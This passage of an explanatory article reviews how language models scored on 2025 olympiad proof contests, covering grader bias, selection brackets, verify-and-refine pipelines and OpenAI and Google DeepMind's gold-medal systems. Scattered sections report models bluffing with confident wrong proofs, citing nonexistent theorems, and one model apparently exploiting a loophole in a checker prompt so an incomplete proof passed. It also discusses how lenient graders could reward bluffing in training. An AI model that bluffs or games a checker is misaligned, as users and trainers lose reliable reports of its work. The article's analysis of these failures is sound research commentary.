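The paper's main text reports this bias as 41.3% more points for OpenAI's models, but its appendix does not support that reading. The appendix describes a permutation test in which the researchers shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI" 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The reported statistic is the 95th percentile of those shuffled gaps, divided by the grader's average score. By that definition, 41.3% measures how large a gap chance alone could easily produce, not the gap the researchers observed. The definition doesn't fit all the results either, because the paper gives −3.7% for o3-mini, and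 the 95th percentile of gaps scattered around zero should be positive.

In the published averages, o4-mini scored the four OpenAI models 8.5 points higher than the human judges did, and the other seven models 2.8 points higher. The difference of 5.7 points is about 60% of the average total that o4-mini awarded, so the bias looks real, although 41.3% is the wrong figure for it. The cause is less clear. The judges found the solutions of o3-mini and o1-pro unusually well organized, so o4-mini may have been rewarding clear presentation, regardless of which model wrote the solution.

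These results also matter for training, since a grader that gives 19.5 points to work worth 0.9 would reward bluffing. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* (2025), a post on the Lemmata blog from that spring, warned that a model trained against such a grader might learn to label hard steps obvious, a tactic jokingly known as "proof by intimidation". The post was more hopeful about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed better at judging proofs than earlier models. It also suggested rewarding specific steps, much as a grading scheme does, because a model can't easily bluff when the grader checks whether each required step is present.

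### Deep Think and Problem 2

Greg Burnham, who writes Lemmata and wrote Epoch AI's articles on the 2025 IMO, used P2 to look for the easiest thing the models could not do. He chose the first step of the proof, which is to keep only *k* + 1 of the roots. Chen's solution notes cover this step in a single sentence. The step works because every divisor of the smaller polynomial also divides the original, so the conditions of the problem still hold.

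None of the models in the USAMO test found this step. Burnham ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini dozens more times without success. He then asked for as many preliminary observations as possible instead of a solution, and the step still never came up. When he described it to o4-mini and asked whether it made sense, the model correctly explained why it did. He thought he might be underestimating how hard the step was to find. His other explanation was that the models had not been trained on proofs, and that such reductions rarely come up in problems with short answers.

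In May 2025, Google's announcement *Gemini 2.5* introduced Deep Think, an experimental mode that considers several hypotheses before responding, and claimed "an impressive score" on the 2025 USAMO without giving a number in the text. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) reported 49.4%, which is 20.7 points out of 42, or about the score for three complete solutions. According to Epoch AI, Google had announced that Deep Think solved P2.

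If so, Deep Think had doubled the score of the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro and solved P2, on which every model in the top group had scored zero. Chen rated P2 at 30 on his difficulty scale, slightly above the typical middle problem. Burnham read the solution and found it reasonably human in style. He thought the problem required careful use of background knowledge and some depth, but no great creativity, and was comparable to P2 of the 2024 IMO, which AlphaProof had solved.

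The evidence is weaker than for the March scores. Google was offering Deep Think only to selected testers, so outsiders could not repeat the run, and Google did not say in its announcement who marked the proofs. The problems had also been public for two months, and worked solutions to all of them were online. Google did not explain how it had trained Deep Think. Burnham thought it plausible that the training had included data generated by AlphaProof. That would have given the model practice with proofs, which he believed the others lacked.

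### What the low scores were taken to mean

In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, were troubled that the models never detected their own failures. A user who receives a confident, plausible but wrong proof has to find the error alone. AlphaProof can fail to find a proof, but Lean prevents it from submitting a false one. Davis and Marcus did not consider the low scores themselves shameful, since many professional mathematicians would have to work hard on these problems. They concluded that getting a model to give up when it cannot solve a problem matters more than getting it to solve more olympiad problems.

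Davis and Marcus also answered two defenders of the models. Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher, had accused Petrov and colleagues of faking their results and posted a proof of P2 by o3 as evidence. Davis and Marcus found that the proof was invalid and that Nestler had missed the kind of error the paper described. The economist Kevin Bryan made the more serious objection that better prompts might have produced better proofs. Davis and Marcus replied that this was possible but that nobody had shown it. In their view, a model that solves a problem only after special prompting has shown some mathematical ability but poor judgment about when to use it.

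Their central observation held up well for the first six models but slightly less well for o3. In the judges' test, two of o3's four attempts at P2 ended with an admission of failure. That is limited evidence, but both admissions involved the same model and problem as Nestler's example.

Mathematicians who work with Lean discussed the study by Petrov and colleagues in their online chat at the start of April. Floris van Doorn thought it supported his view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted checker, though he granted that new techniques might change this. Kevin Buzzard thought it gave a far more accurate idea of the models' mathematical ability than tests with numerical answers, because guessing a number is often much easier than proving it is right. Oliver Nash was more cautious. He pointed out that USAMO problems are so hard that many capable mathematicians without olympiad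 training would also do very badly, and that a test on which nearly everyone scores zero gives little information about how far short they fall.

The same discussion produced an informal test with easier material. Jireh Loreaux always asked language models to prove a result from undergraduate analysis, that a sequentially compact metric space is compact, and they had always failed. The proof is in many textbooks, so it was surely in the training data. If the models were only reproducing that data, this should have been one of the first proofs they got right. Claude 3.7 and o1 both got it wrong when Kim Morrison tried them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an argument that proved circular when she questioned it further. About two weeks later, another participant posted a proof by the newly released o4-mini that seemed to be right.

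Burnham had drawn a very different lesson from the March results, even about o3-mini, which came last with 0.9 points. In his August article for Epoch AI, he recalled writing at the time that the model already had much of the "raw material" for many of the USAMO problems, including P2, and that minor improvements would probably be enough to solve them. He saw Deep Think's later success as the realization of that potential.

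The evidence partly supports his view. Claude's fragment of the right argument on P2 fits it, and so does the rapid rise in P1 scores from almost nothing to nearly full marks. His own experiments that spring fit it less well. In dozens of attempts, models stronger than o3-mini failed to find the opening step of P2, though they could follow it when shown. Whether "minor" is the right word depends on how much Google had to change to get Deep Think to find that step.

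He was partly talking about something different from Davis and Marcus, because a model can have most of the ideas for a proof and still be unable to tell when the proof is broken. Andy Jiang, another participant in the Lean discussion, proposed an experiment relevant to both points, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about 500 attempts at each problem and rate its confidence in each one, and the judges would mark only the attempt it rated highest. The extra computation would help only if the model tended to be more confident in its correct proofs. A model that easily mistakes its own flawed proofs for correct ones would just select a more convincing flawed proof.

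## Publicly available models on the IMO problems, July 2025

Balunovic and colleagues soon tested something close to Andy Jiang's idea of having a model write many proofs and submit only its favorite. When the IMO problems came out in July 2025, they had public models write 32 proofs for every submission and choose which one to submit. The best model scored 16 of 42 points, three short of that year's cutoff for a bronze medal.

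Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported a far better result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the same models. They put its solutions through repeated rounds of checking and correction and counted five of the six problems as solved. That would be worth 35 points, compared with the model's average of 13.3 in MathArena's test. Part of the difference arises because correction can repair a flawed solution and selection can't, and part comes from how Huang and Yang counted their successes.

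### MathArena's scores

MathArena's researchers kept most of their method from the USAMO, including four runs per model on each problem and two judges for each proof. With six problems, the judges had 24 proofs from each model to mark.

| Average points | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1, May 28 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
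| P2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| P3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| P4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| P5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| P6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost of one run | $53.61 | $107.99 | $55.83 | $25.84 | $131.96 | $14.88 |

The first published results did not include GPT-5. Marcus's *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* listed the other five models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly in front at 13.3 points, about 32% of the total. MathArena added GPT-5 to the table after OpenAI released it on August 7. Its 16 points raised the top score to the 38% that the later paper gives.

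GPT-5's result is also weaker evidence of ability on unseen problems than Gemini's, because the problems had been public for about three weeks when GPT-5 was released. But GPT-5 scored zero on P2 and P6 in all four runs, so it had evidently not memorized a full set of solutions.

Grok 4's score is less certain. The table lists 5.0 points, or 12%, but Huang and Yang quote 21.4% from MathArena's website, which would be 9 points. Many of Grok 4's first responses gave a final answer with almost no argument, and a rerun with different instructions could explain the gap.

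Epoch AI looked at the best of Gemini's four runs, rather than the average, and found that it had solved P3 and earned substantial partial credit on two easier problems. No public model had so clearly solved a medium-difficulty IMO problem before on an exam it could not have seen. Gemini still cited nonexistent theorems when it was stuck, but less often than on the USAMO that spring. The models were also less likely to box a whole proof as if it were a number.

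### How the knockout bracket works

For each answer, the model writes 32 separate proofs. It then compares them in pairs and picks the better proof of each pair. It repeats this with the 16 winners, and so on, until one proof remains after five rounds and 31 comparisons. Only that proof goes to the human judges. Over four runs of six problems, a model writes 768 proofs and submits 24.

The method comes from an earlier experiment in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and compared several ways of choosing one. Without selection, a proof was correct 26% of the time. Choosing a proof that o4-mini had labeled correct, or had scored highly on a 0 to 7 scale, raised this to about 36%. Pairwise comparison raised it to 47% in a tournament that didn't eliminate proofs after a loss. A knockout tournament was about three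 percentage points less accurate but needed far fewer comparisons. Pairwise comparison probably works better because a lenient grader gives many flawed proofs the same high mark, while comparing two proofs forces it to find some difference between them.

A small calculation shows how much a mediocre judge can achieve this way. Suppose a share *p* of the proofs in a round are sound, and the model picks the sound one with probability *q* whenever it compares a sound proof with a flawed one. The expected share in the next round is then roughly

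$$p' = p^2 + 2q\,p(1-p)$$

If 10% of the drafts are sound and *q* is 0.8, the winner after five rounds is sound about 62% of the time. This falls to 22% if *q* is 0.6, and to 10% if the model chooses at random. If none of the drafts are sound, the winner can't be sound either, however good the judge is.

MathArena did not have people grade all the rejected drafts, so nobody measured directly how much the bracket added on the IMO problems. One judge read some of the 32 raw responses, found many of them very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without selection. This rough estimate suggests that the bracket at least doubled or tripled the scores of the top two models.

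The same judge noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors, which slightly eases the worry that a model would pick its most convincing wrong proof. A better judge would still help. *The Open Proof Corpus* also found that three of the four models it tested were worst at judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 79% of its own proofs and 81% to 92% of those by the other three models. A later study, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), introduced a dedicated proof grader that selected better proofs than a knockout tournament did.

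Gemini's 24 submitted IMO answers cost about $432, or $18 each, while its 24 single attempts at the USAMO had cost $6.23 in total. The IMO answers therefore cost about 70 times as much, which is close to what one would expect from 32 drafts and 31 comparisons per answer.

### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, used a scaffold that tries to repair a proof instead of just choosing one. The same model does all the work, under different prompts:

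1. It drafts a solution. The prompt puts rigor above reaching an answer, and tells the model to report partial results it can prove if it can't finish.
2. It reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
3. It checks the solution line by line as if it were an IMO grader and writes a "bug report". A critical error breaks the argument. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The model may not fix anything at this stage.
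4. It can then review the report and delete complaints that are themselves mistaken. This step is optional.
5. It revises the solution in light of the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang ran this whole procedure repeatedly on each problem. They gave the model no web search, code or other tools.

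The second step matters because Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens on one response. Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on the first draft and concluded that the limit was too low for a typical IMO problem. A bracket of 32 drafts uses far more tokens overall, but each draft starts from scratch under the same limit. The review step gives the model another 32,768 tokens to build on the work it has already done.

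If all 32 drafts have a gap, the bracket still submits a proof with a gap. A correction loop gives the model a chance to fill any gap that the checker finds. MathArena's researchers had commented that Gemini's partial solutions often failed on "relatively minor logical issues", which such a loop should be able to fix.

Huang and Yang, like MathArena's judge, found the first drafts poor. According to them, the final result was better because the model can often recognize a fault in a proof even when it could not avoid making it. They believed from long use that the checker seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure this.

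### Hints, reruns and later versions

The pipeline solved P1 to P5, the same five problems that the experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved. On P6, a tiling problem, it found an easy upper bound of 4,048 tiles and then tried to prove that fewer tiles could not work. Its proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares. A wide tile can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's.

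Huang and Yang printed all five proofs in full, so anyone can check them. But the judgment that all five are correct is their own, not that of the IMO's coordinators or of judges who marked the proofs blind against a fixed scheme.

The first two versions of the paper also relied on hints. Huang and Yang told Gemini to use induction on P1 and analytic geometry (coordinates) on P2. Apart from P6, these were the problems on which it had done worst in MathArena's test, with averages of 1.0 and 0. Without these two problems, the original claim comes to three problems and 21 points, enough for a bronze medal.

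Huang and Yang argued that the hints only saved time, because a larger system would try such standard methods anyway. That is plausible, since induction and coordinates are among the first things a trained student would consider. In the third version of their paper, dated July 31, they reported that the pipeline had solved both problems without hints, with more sampling but no other changes. The hints were therefore not essential, but it is unclear how much they helped, because Huang and Yang don't say how much more sampling was needed.

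The fourth version of the paper, retitled *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, adds runs with Grok 4 and GPT-5 and reports that each solved P1 to P5 without hints. The GPT-5 runs must have taken place in August or later, when solutions had been online for weeks. The paper gives an accuracy of about 85.7% for all three models, which doesn't quite match five complete solutions. Those would earn 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%, and 85.7% would require another point from P6.

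Huang and Yang compare that figure with the 31.6% that Gemini earned with best-of-32, but the two were measured differently. MathArena averaged all four runs of each model, including failures. Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, and reported that solution. A scaffold that solves a problem in only 5% of its runs would average about 0.35 points on it under MathArena's scoring, but would have a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 runs.

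Huang and Yang left the number of runs open, and they also repeated the checking and correction a "sufficient" number of times without naming a limit. They chose the hints after the problems were public, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the exam, and they say they had been using the checker since well before it.

### What happened when other people ran the pipeline

The cleanest test of the pipeline was on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a proof contest for university students. Huang and Yang had put their code online before the contest, and MathArena ran it on the exam with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. Gemini without the pipeline scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, experts on MathArena's team marked the ten problems using schemes they had written. This time Huang and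 Yang neither chose the problems nor marked the answers, and the improvement was still large. The exam was much easier for Gemini than the IMO, though, so the pipeline had better drafts to work on.

The gain was far smaller on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the pipeline on 30 olympiad problems. Experts marked each solution out of 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37 of 210 points (17.6%) alone and 52 (24.8%) with the pipeline.

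Most of those 15 extra points came from problems that had already appeared in contests. The pipeline gained 8 points on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and 5 on altered versions of the six IMO 2024 problems, but only 2 on 18 newly written ones. Familiarity with the old problems might have helped the model find and fix its mistakes. With so few problems, the difference could also have come from one or two lucky solutions.

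*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pipeline may restart up to 100 times on an IMO-level problem and can cost more than $300 per problem. It also reports that in the test by Luong and colleagues, the pipeline produced a solution that passed all five checks on 28 of the 30 problems, and that most of these solutions were completely wrong. The 52 points awarded could include at most seven perfect proofs, so at least 21 of the 28 accepted solutions fell short of full marks.

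A bad proof can pass all five checks more easily than the number of checks suggests. If the checker missed a fatal error 30% of the time, and its misses were independent, a bad proof would pass all five only 0.24% of the time. But if 100 restarts each produced one bad proof to check, the chance that at least one passed would still be about one in five. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because the same model does every check and may miss the same error each time. Repeated correction can make this worse, since the model keeps rewriting the proof until its own checker finds no errors.

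Dang and colleagues examined one accepted solution that the model had explicitly labeled incomplete. The problem was to find every function with a certain property. The solution showed that 1/*x* was the only one-to-one function that worked, but it did not rule out functions that are not one-to-one. Dang and colleagues think the model had exploited a loophole in the checker's prompt. This seems plausible because the solver's prompt invites honest partial results, while the checker's prompt asks only for faults in the steps shown, and a partial proof can have none.

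Dang and colleagues built a scaffold that tries to avoid this trap. When a proof stalls, the scaffold takes out a doubtful step and has fresh copies of the model try to prove both the step and its opposite. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 55% on the same 30 problems. A version without this procedure scored 34.3% with a generous budget of about 2.1 million tokens per problem, so the difference a scaffold makes does not depend only on how much computation it uses.

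The false acceptances affect how to read the claim of five solved IMO problems. A contestant has to decide which proof to submit without knowing whether it is right. If the pipeline accepts wrong proofs as well as right ones, someone has to tell them apart, which a person can do easily when the problem has a published solution. Even if the printed proofs are all correct, they do not show how often the pipeline would have chosen them on its own.

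## The gold-medal scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind could run the models that the two companies tested on the 2025 IMO. On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved P1 to P5, and two days later Google DeepMind announced the same result for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Each model scored 35 of 42 points. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medalists to mark its own.

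Both systems read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in natural language within the contest's time limit. In 2024, AlphaProof had needed days of computation and experts to translate the problems into Lean.

Neither company published a technical description of its system at the time. The evidence about their methods comes mainly from announcements, social media posts and interviews, which leave out most of what another laboratory would need to reproduce the work.

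### What OpenAI said about its model

OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or outside help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown said they gave the model the problems at about 1 a.m. their time, once the contestants had finished and the organizers had posted them. Hsu kept the computer systems stable while Wei read the model's partial work as it appeared.

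The three were the core team, though they relied on the work of many colleagues. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the final push for the IMO took about two months. Brown said that the technique was mostly Wei's and that many people at OpenAI were skeptical of it. About two months before the contest, one colleague put the chance of gold at less than one in three.

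OpenAI's main claim was that its methods were general. Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". He added that the same reinforcement learning system had produced ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI's entry in a programming contest. That entry came second after writing code for nearly ten hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

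A general method can still involve a lot of mathematical preparation, and Brown also said that OpenAI had spent months collecting high-quality mathematics data and training on it. The programming result is some evidence that the method works outside mathematics, but it came from a different model. Outsiders could not test the IMO model on other tasks, so they could not tell whether gaining its skill at proofs had weakened its other abilities.

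Wei's second claim concerned computation during the exam. Brown said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, thought for seconds and its Deep Research tool for minutes, while the new model thought for hours. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu said that the team had increased the thinking time toward the end of the project, with surprisingly large gains. She began to think gold was within reach when Wei graded one especially slow internal test.

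The model also worked on several lines of reasoning at once. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had scaled up parallel computation and that there was "a multi-agent component to that", but he would not describe it further. Tworek had said that the team used no special evaluation framework. Both statements could be true if the coordination between attempts was part of OpenAI's general system rather than built for the exam. It is unclear whether the model chose between finished proofs, as in MathArena's best-of-32 test, or combined ideas from unfinished ones.

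The time limit restricts elapsed time but not the total amount of work. If 100 copies of a model ran in parallel for 4.5 hours, they would do a total of 450 hours of work. OpenAI did not disclose the number of parallel attempts or the cost per problem.

### "No answer" on Problem 6

OpenAI's model did not submit a proof for P6. Hsu said the team had used a lot of computation on the problem and the model had eventually responded "No answer". When working on hard problems, it often wrote remarks such as "Seems hard". Brown, who could not follow the proofs, said he could still tell how an attempt was going because the model wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it wasn't.

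This was a clear change from the USAMO test that spring, in which public models almost always presented their failed proofs as finished. Wei told Scientific American that the model's ability to recognize what it did not know was an early sign of progress. Brown said a Stanford mathematician had been sending him the same research problem whenever a new reasoning model came out, and each earlier model had returned a wrong solution. The new model could not solve it either, but recognized that it had failed.

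Two examples chosen by the developer do not show how reliably the model can tell when it has failed, and Brown claimed only that it admitted failure "more frequently". A measurement would also need to count the problems it gave up on but could have solved, since a model that always answered "No answer" would never submit a false proof. On the six IMO problems, at least, the model was right each time about whether to submit a proof or give up. Huang and Yang's pipeline was much less reliable at this.

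OpenAI did not explain how it had trained this behavior. The ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to admit failure, because a wrong guess costs nothing. One remedy is to give a reward of 0 for "No answer" and subtract a penalty *c* for a wrong proof. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, submitting a proof is worthwhile only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

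With a penalty of 1, the model should submit a proof if the proof is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%. The model would still have to learn to estimate this probability, which is harder than applying the threshold.

Wei thought P6 was beyond any current system. He said models were better at problems that break down into many small steps than at problems that require a leap of insight, which he considered common in combinatorics. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model did better on problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, than on IMO problems. He attributed the difference to the Putnam's shorter time per problem and greater emphasis on knowledge.

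### Google DeepMind's advanced Deep Think

Google DeepMind said more about how its system works, though only briefly. Luong and Lockhart say that Deep Think uses "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before giving a final answer. Combining solutions goes further than MathArena's knockout bracket, which only selected a proof. Luong and Lockhart do not say how many solutions the model explored or how it combined them.

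For the IMO, the company trained this version of Gemini further with what it called novel reinforcement learning techniques. These could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model two direct aids:

- a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems
- general hints in its instructions on how to approach IMO problems

Luong and Lockhart mention the corpus separately from the training, which suggests that the model could consult the solutions during the exam. Contestants also study old solutions but cannot bring them into the exam. The hints were probably less helpful than those in Huang and Yang's first runs, which named a method for a particular problem, but Google did not include the hints in its announcement, so readers could not judge how general they were.

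The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a Google DeepMind researcher, said a Deep Think system could reach the same score without the IMO material or special instructions. These aids could still have made that score more likely, but the article doesn't give a number of attempts from which to estimate the difference.

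The same article reports that Gemini used no external tools and had extra thinking time. Luong and Lockhart do not mention tools or say what the model did on P6, but they say the IMO confirmed the submitted answers as "complete and correct solutions". Read literally, this implies that Google submitted nothing for P6, since any answer to it would have been incomplete or wrong. Whether the model gave up or Google's staff withheld a failed attempt is unknown.

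### How the two systems compare

The table sets out what the companies and their staff stated, along with outside readers' descriptions of the proofs.

| | OpenAI's experimental model | Google DeepMind's advanced Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | General-purpose reasoning model with "very little" IMO-specific work | Version of Gemini with further training that drew on proof data, plus aids for the IMO |
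| Inputs | Official problem statements, with no IMO-specific context | Official problem statements, a corpus of solutions and general hints |
| Time | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Compute disclosed | No amount or cost; hours of thinking and parallel computation | No amount or cost; extended and parallel thinking |
| Style of proof | Informal and sometimes repetitive, published unedited | Polished and conventionally structured |
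| Availability | In July 2025, no release planned for several months | Full model for selected mathematicians; a faster version for subscribers from August 1 |

The South China Morning Post described both systems as general-purpose reasoning models. This is accurate in that neither was a specialized theorem prover like AlphaProof, but OpenAI made a stronger claim. Its researcher Aidan McLaughlin said the company had given its model no IMO-specific context, while Google openly had. Ramasesh's statement narrows this difference if the system he described also lacked the further training on proofs, but it is unclear from the report whether it had that training.

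The two models' proofs looked very different. Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis thought Deep Think's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing. They compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. On P2, a geometry problem, Deep Think gave a classical argument, while OpenAI's model translated everything into algebra and wrote more than 300 lines of calculation. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* found a valid proof in OpenAI's answer to P4 but thought it spent a long time going around in circles.

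Davis and Marcus suspected from the style of the proofs that OpenAI's system was not simply a standard language model, so they doubted that its abilities would carry over to other fields. Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and attributed it to the small team not having worked much on readability. The team had considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but published the originals for transparency.

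DeepSeek's R1-Zero makes Wei's explanation more likely. It was an ordinary language model that learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, and it also wrote text that was hard to read. Training that rewards correct work and gives little weight to how it reads can therefore produce strange prose, so such prose is weak evidence that the underlying design was unusual.

### How a model can learn from proofs that no program can check

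Wei said the IMO had required OpenAI to go beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards, since no program can reliably mark a proof written in ordinary English. The team first became excited about its technique when it saw progress on such "hard-to-verify tasks". Hsu later said that one of the main contributions to the result was the ability to grade outputs when there is no single right answer.

She did not say what did the grading. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that a company could not hire enough people to grade proofs for reinforcement learning. Another model therefore probably did at least some of the grading, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. The published techniques below only illustrate how such training can work.

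The simplest approach is to replace the answer-checking program with a model that awards points. DeepSeek's formula for comparing attempts, described earlier for right and wrong answers, also works with scores from 0 to 7. Suppose a model writes four proofs of the same theorem and an accurate grader gives them 7, 6, 1 and 0 points. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 3.04, so their weights are about +1.15, +0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. Training makes the first two proofs more likely and the last two less likely.

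Suppose the last proof is a confident bluff and a lenient grader gives it 6 points. The weights change to about +0.85, +0.43, −1.71 and +0.43. Training then encourages the bluff and discourages the 1-point attempt twice as strongly as before, even if that attempt was an honest partial result.

As part of Google's IMO project, Luong and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could grade proofs. They gave it each problem with a reference solution, grading guidelines and the proof to be marked. For 14 public systems, its average scores on the 30 harder problems had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.87 for 170 internal systems that Google had developed on the way to its gold medal.

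Those averages hide errors in grading individual proofs, and a training algorithm would have to rely on the individual grades. The grader sometimes missed a serious logical error and sometimes marked down a correct proof for being unconventional. Luong and colleagues also asked models to grade individual proofs without reference solutions or guidelines, sorting them into four categories (correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect) that were about equally common. The best of them, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, and the gold-medal Deep Think 50.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

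The reference solution and guidelines probably account for some of the difference between these results, but averaging over many proofs also makes a grader look better. Luong and colleagues used the automatic grader to evaluate models, and they do not say that Google used it as a reward in training.

Other methods try to make the reward harder to exploit. Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI had earlier judged each step of a solution instead of just the result, which improved accuracy on a standard mathematics test. In DeepSeekMath-V2, published four months after the IMO, Shao and colleagues trained a model to find faults in proofs and used its scores to reward the model that wrote them. They also rewarded the proof-writing model for judging its own proofs accurately, including admitting gaps. Such a reward would encourage the kind of behavior OpenAI reported on P6, but OpenAI may not have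 trained its model this way.

Both companies could have used Lean to check proofs instead. Brown said OpenAI chose ordinary language because its priority was general reasoning, although he considered Lean valuable to mathematicians. Wei added that people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalize. Without Lean, neither system's proofs came with the guarantee of correctness that AlphaProof's had.

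### The gold-medal model and the one Google released

On August 1, Google made a version of Deep Think available to paying subscribers. Logan Kilpatrick of Google first called it the model that had won gold, then corrected himself, saying it was a faster variation for daily use and the full model was going to a group of mathematicians (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* adds that the public version could run code and search the web within the Gemini app. Outside tests of that version therefore could not confirm the July result.

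OpenAI's model was further from release. Hsu said the new capabilities were not in GPT-5, and Tworek thought a public release was possible by the end of the year. Brown wanted to give mathematicians access sooner, but the team had not worked out how.

Google published a comparison of its two versions. On the 400 short-answer problems in the test set by Luong and colleagues, the gold-medal model scored 80.0% and the public one 71.8%. On the 30 harder proof problems, they scored 65.7% and 37.6%, so whatever separated the two versions, whether thinking time or training, mattered far more for writing proofs than for finding answers. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that newer versions of Deep Think reached up to 90% on the same proof problems as they used more computation.

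The harder set also gives a rough idea of how the gold-medal model would have done on other exams. It includes three complete exams of six new problems each, which IMO medalists wrote to match the contest's style and difficulty. The model scored 61.1% on these, an average of 25.7 points out of 42 per exam. It scored 32 points on altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, above that year's gold cutoff of 29, and 29 points on the 2025 USAMO.

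These scores may slightly overstate the model's ability, because Google had used the same problems to compare its 170 internal systems. If the new sets are as close to a real IMO as their writers intended, an average of 25.7 suggests that the model would not reliably score 35 points.

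## What the six IMO 2025 problems required

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems solved the same five problems and missed the same one. Epoch AI's list of MOHS ratings shows the gap in difficulty between the five solved problems and the one missed. The answers below come from Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025).

| | Subject | MOHS | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics, geometry | 5 | Cover a triangle of points with lines | 0, 1 or 3 lines can be "sunny" |
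| P2 | Geometry | 20 | Prove that a line touches a circle | Proof only |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | Bound a function that obeys a divisibility rule | *c* = 4 |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | Find the starting values of a sequence built from divisors | 6 · 12^*e* · *ℓ*, with *ℓ* not divisible by 2 or 5 |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | Decide who wins a number game | Alice if *λ* > 1/√2, Bazza if *λ* < 1/√2 |
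| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Tile a grid, leaving one gap in each row and column | 2,112 tiles |

No problem was rated between 25 and 50, where an IMO's two hard problems usually fall. In Chen's ratings for 2000 to 2024, only the 2001 exam has at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only P6 of 2007 and P6 of 2020 are rated 50. A 25 is also very low for a P3, since Chen puts even the most accessible third and sixth problems at about 35.

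Chen, one of the coordinators who marked P3, writes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that he tried the problem himself and had a full written solution within an hour. He normally considers himself lucky to solve a P3 or P6 within 4.5 hours, so he knew at once that the medal cutoffs would be high. The contestants ranked 9th to 90th essentially all solved five problems, and 45 of them tied on 35 points. Only six contestants solved P6.

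### Problem 3

The problem concerns functions *f* that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers. Such a function is "bonza" if, for every *a* and *b*,

$$f(a)\ \text{divides}\ b^a-f(b)^{f(a)}$$

Contestants had to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every bonza function and every *n*. The function *f*(*n*) = *n* is bonza because it makes the right-hand side zero, so *c* is at least 1.

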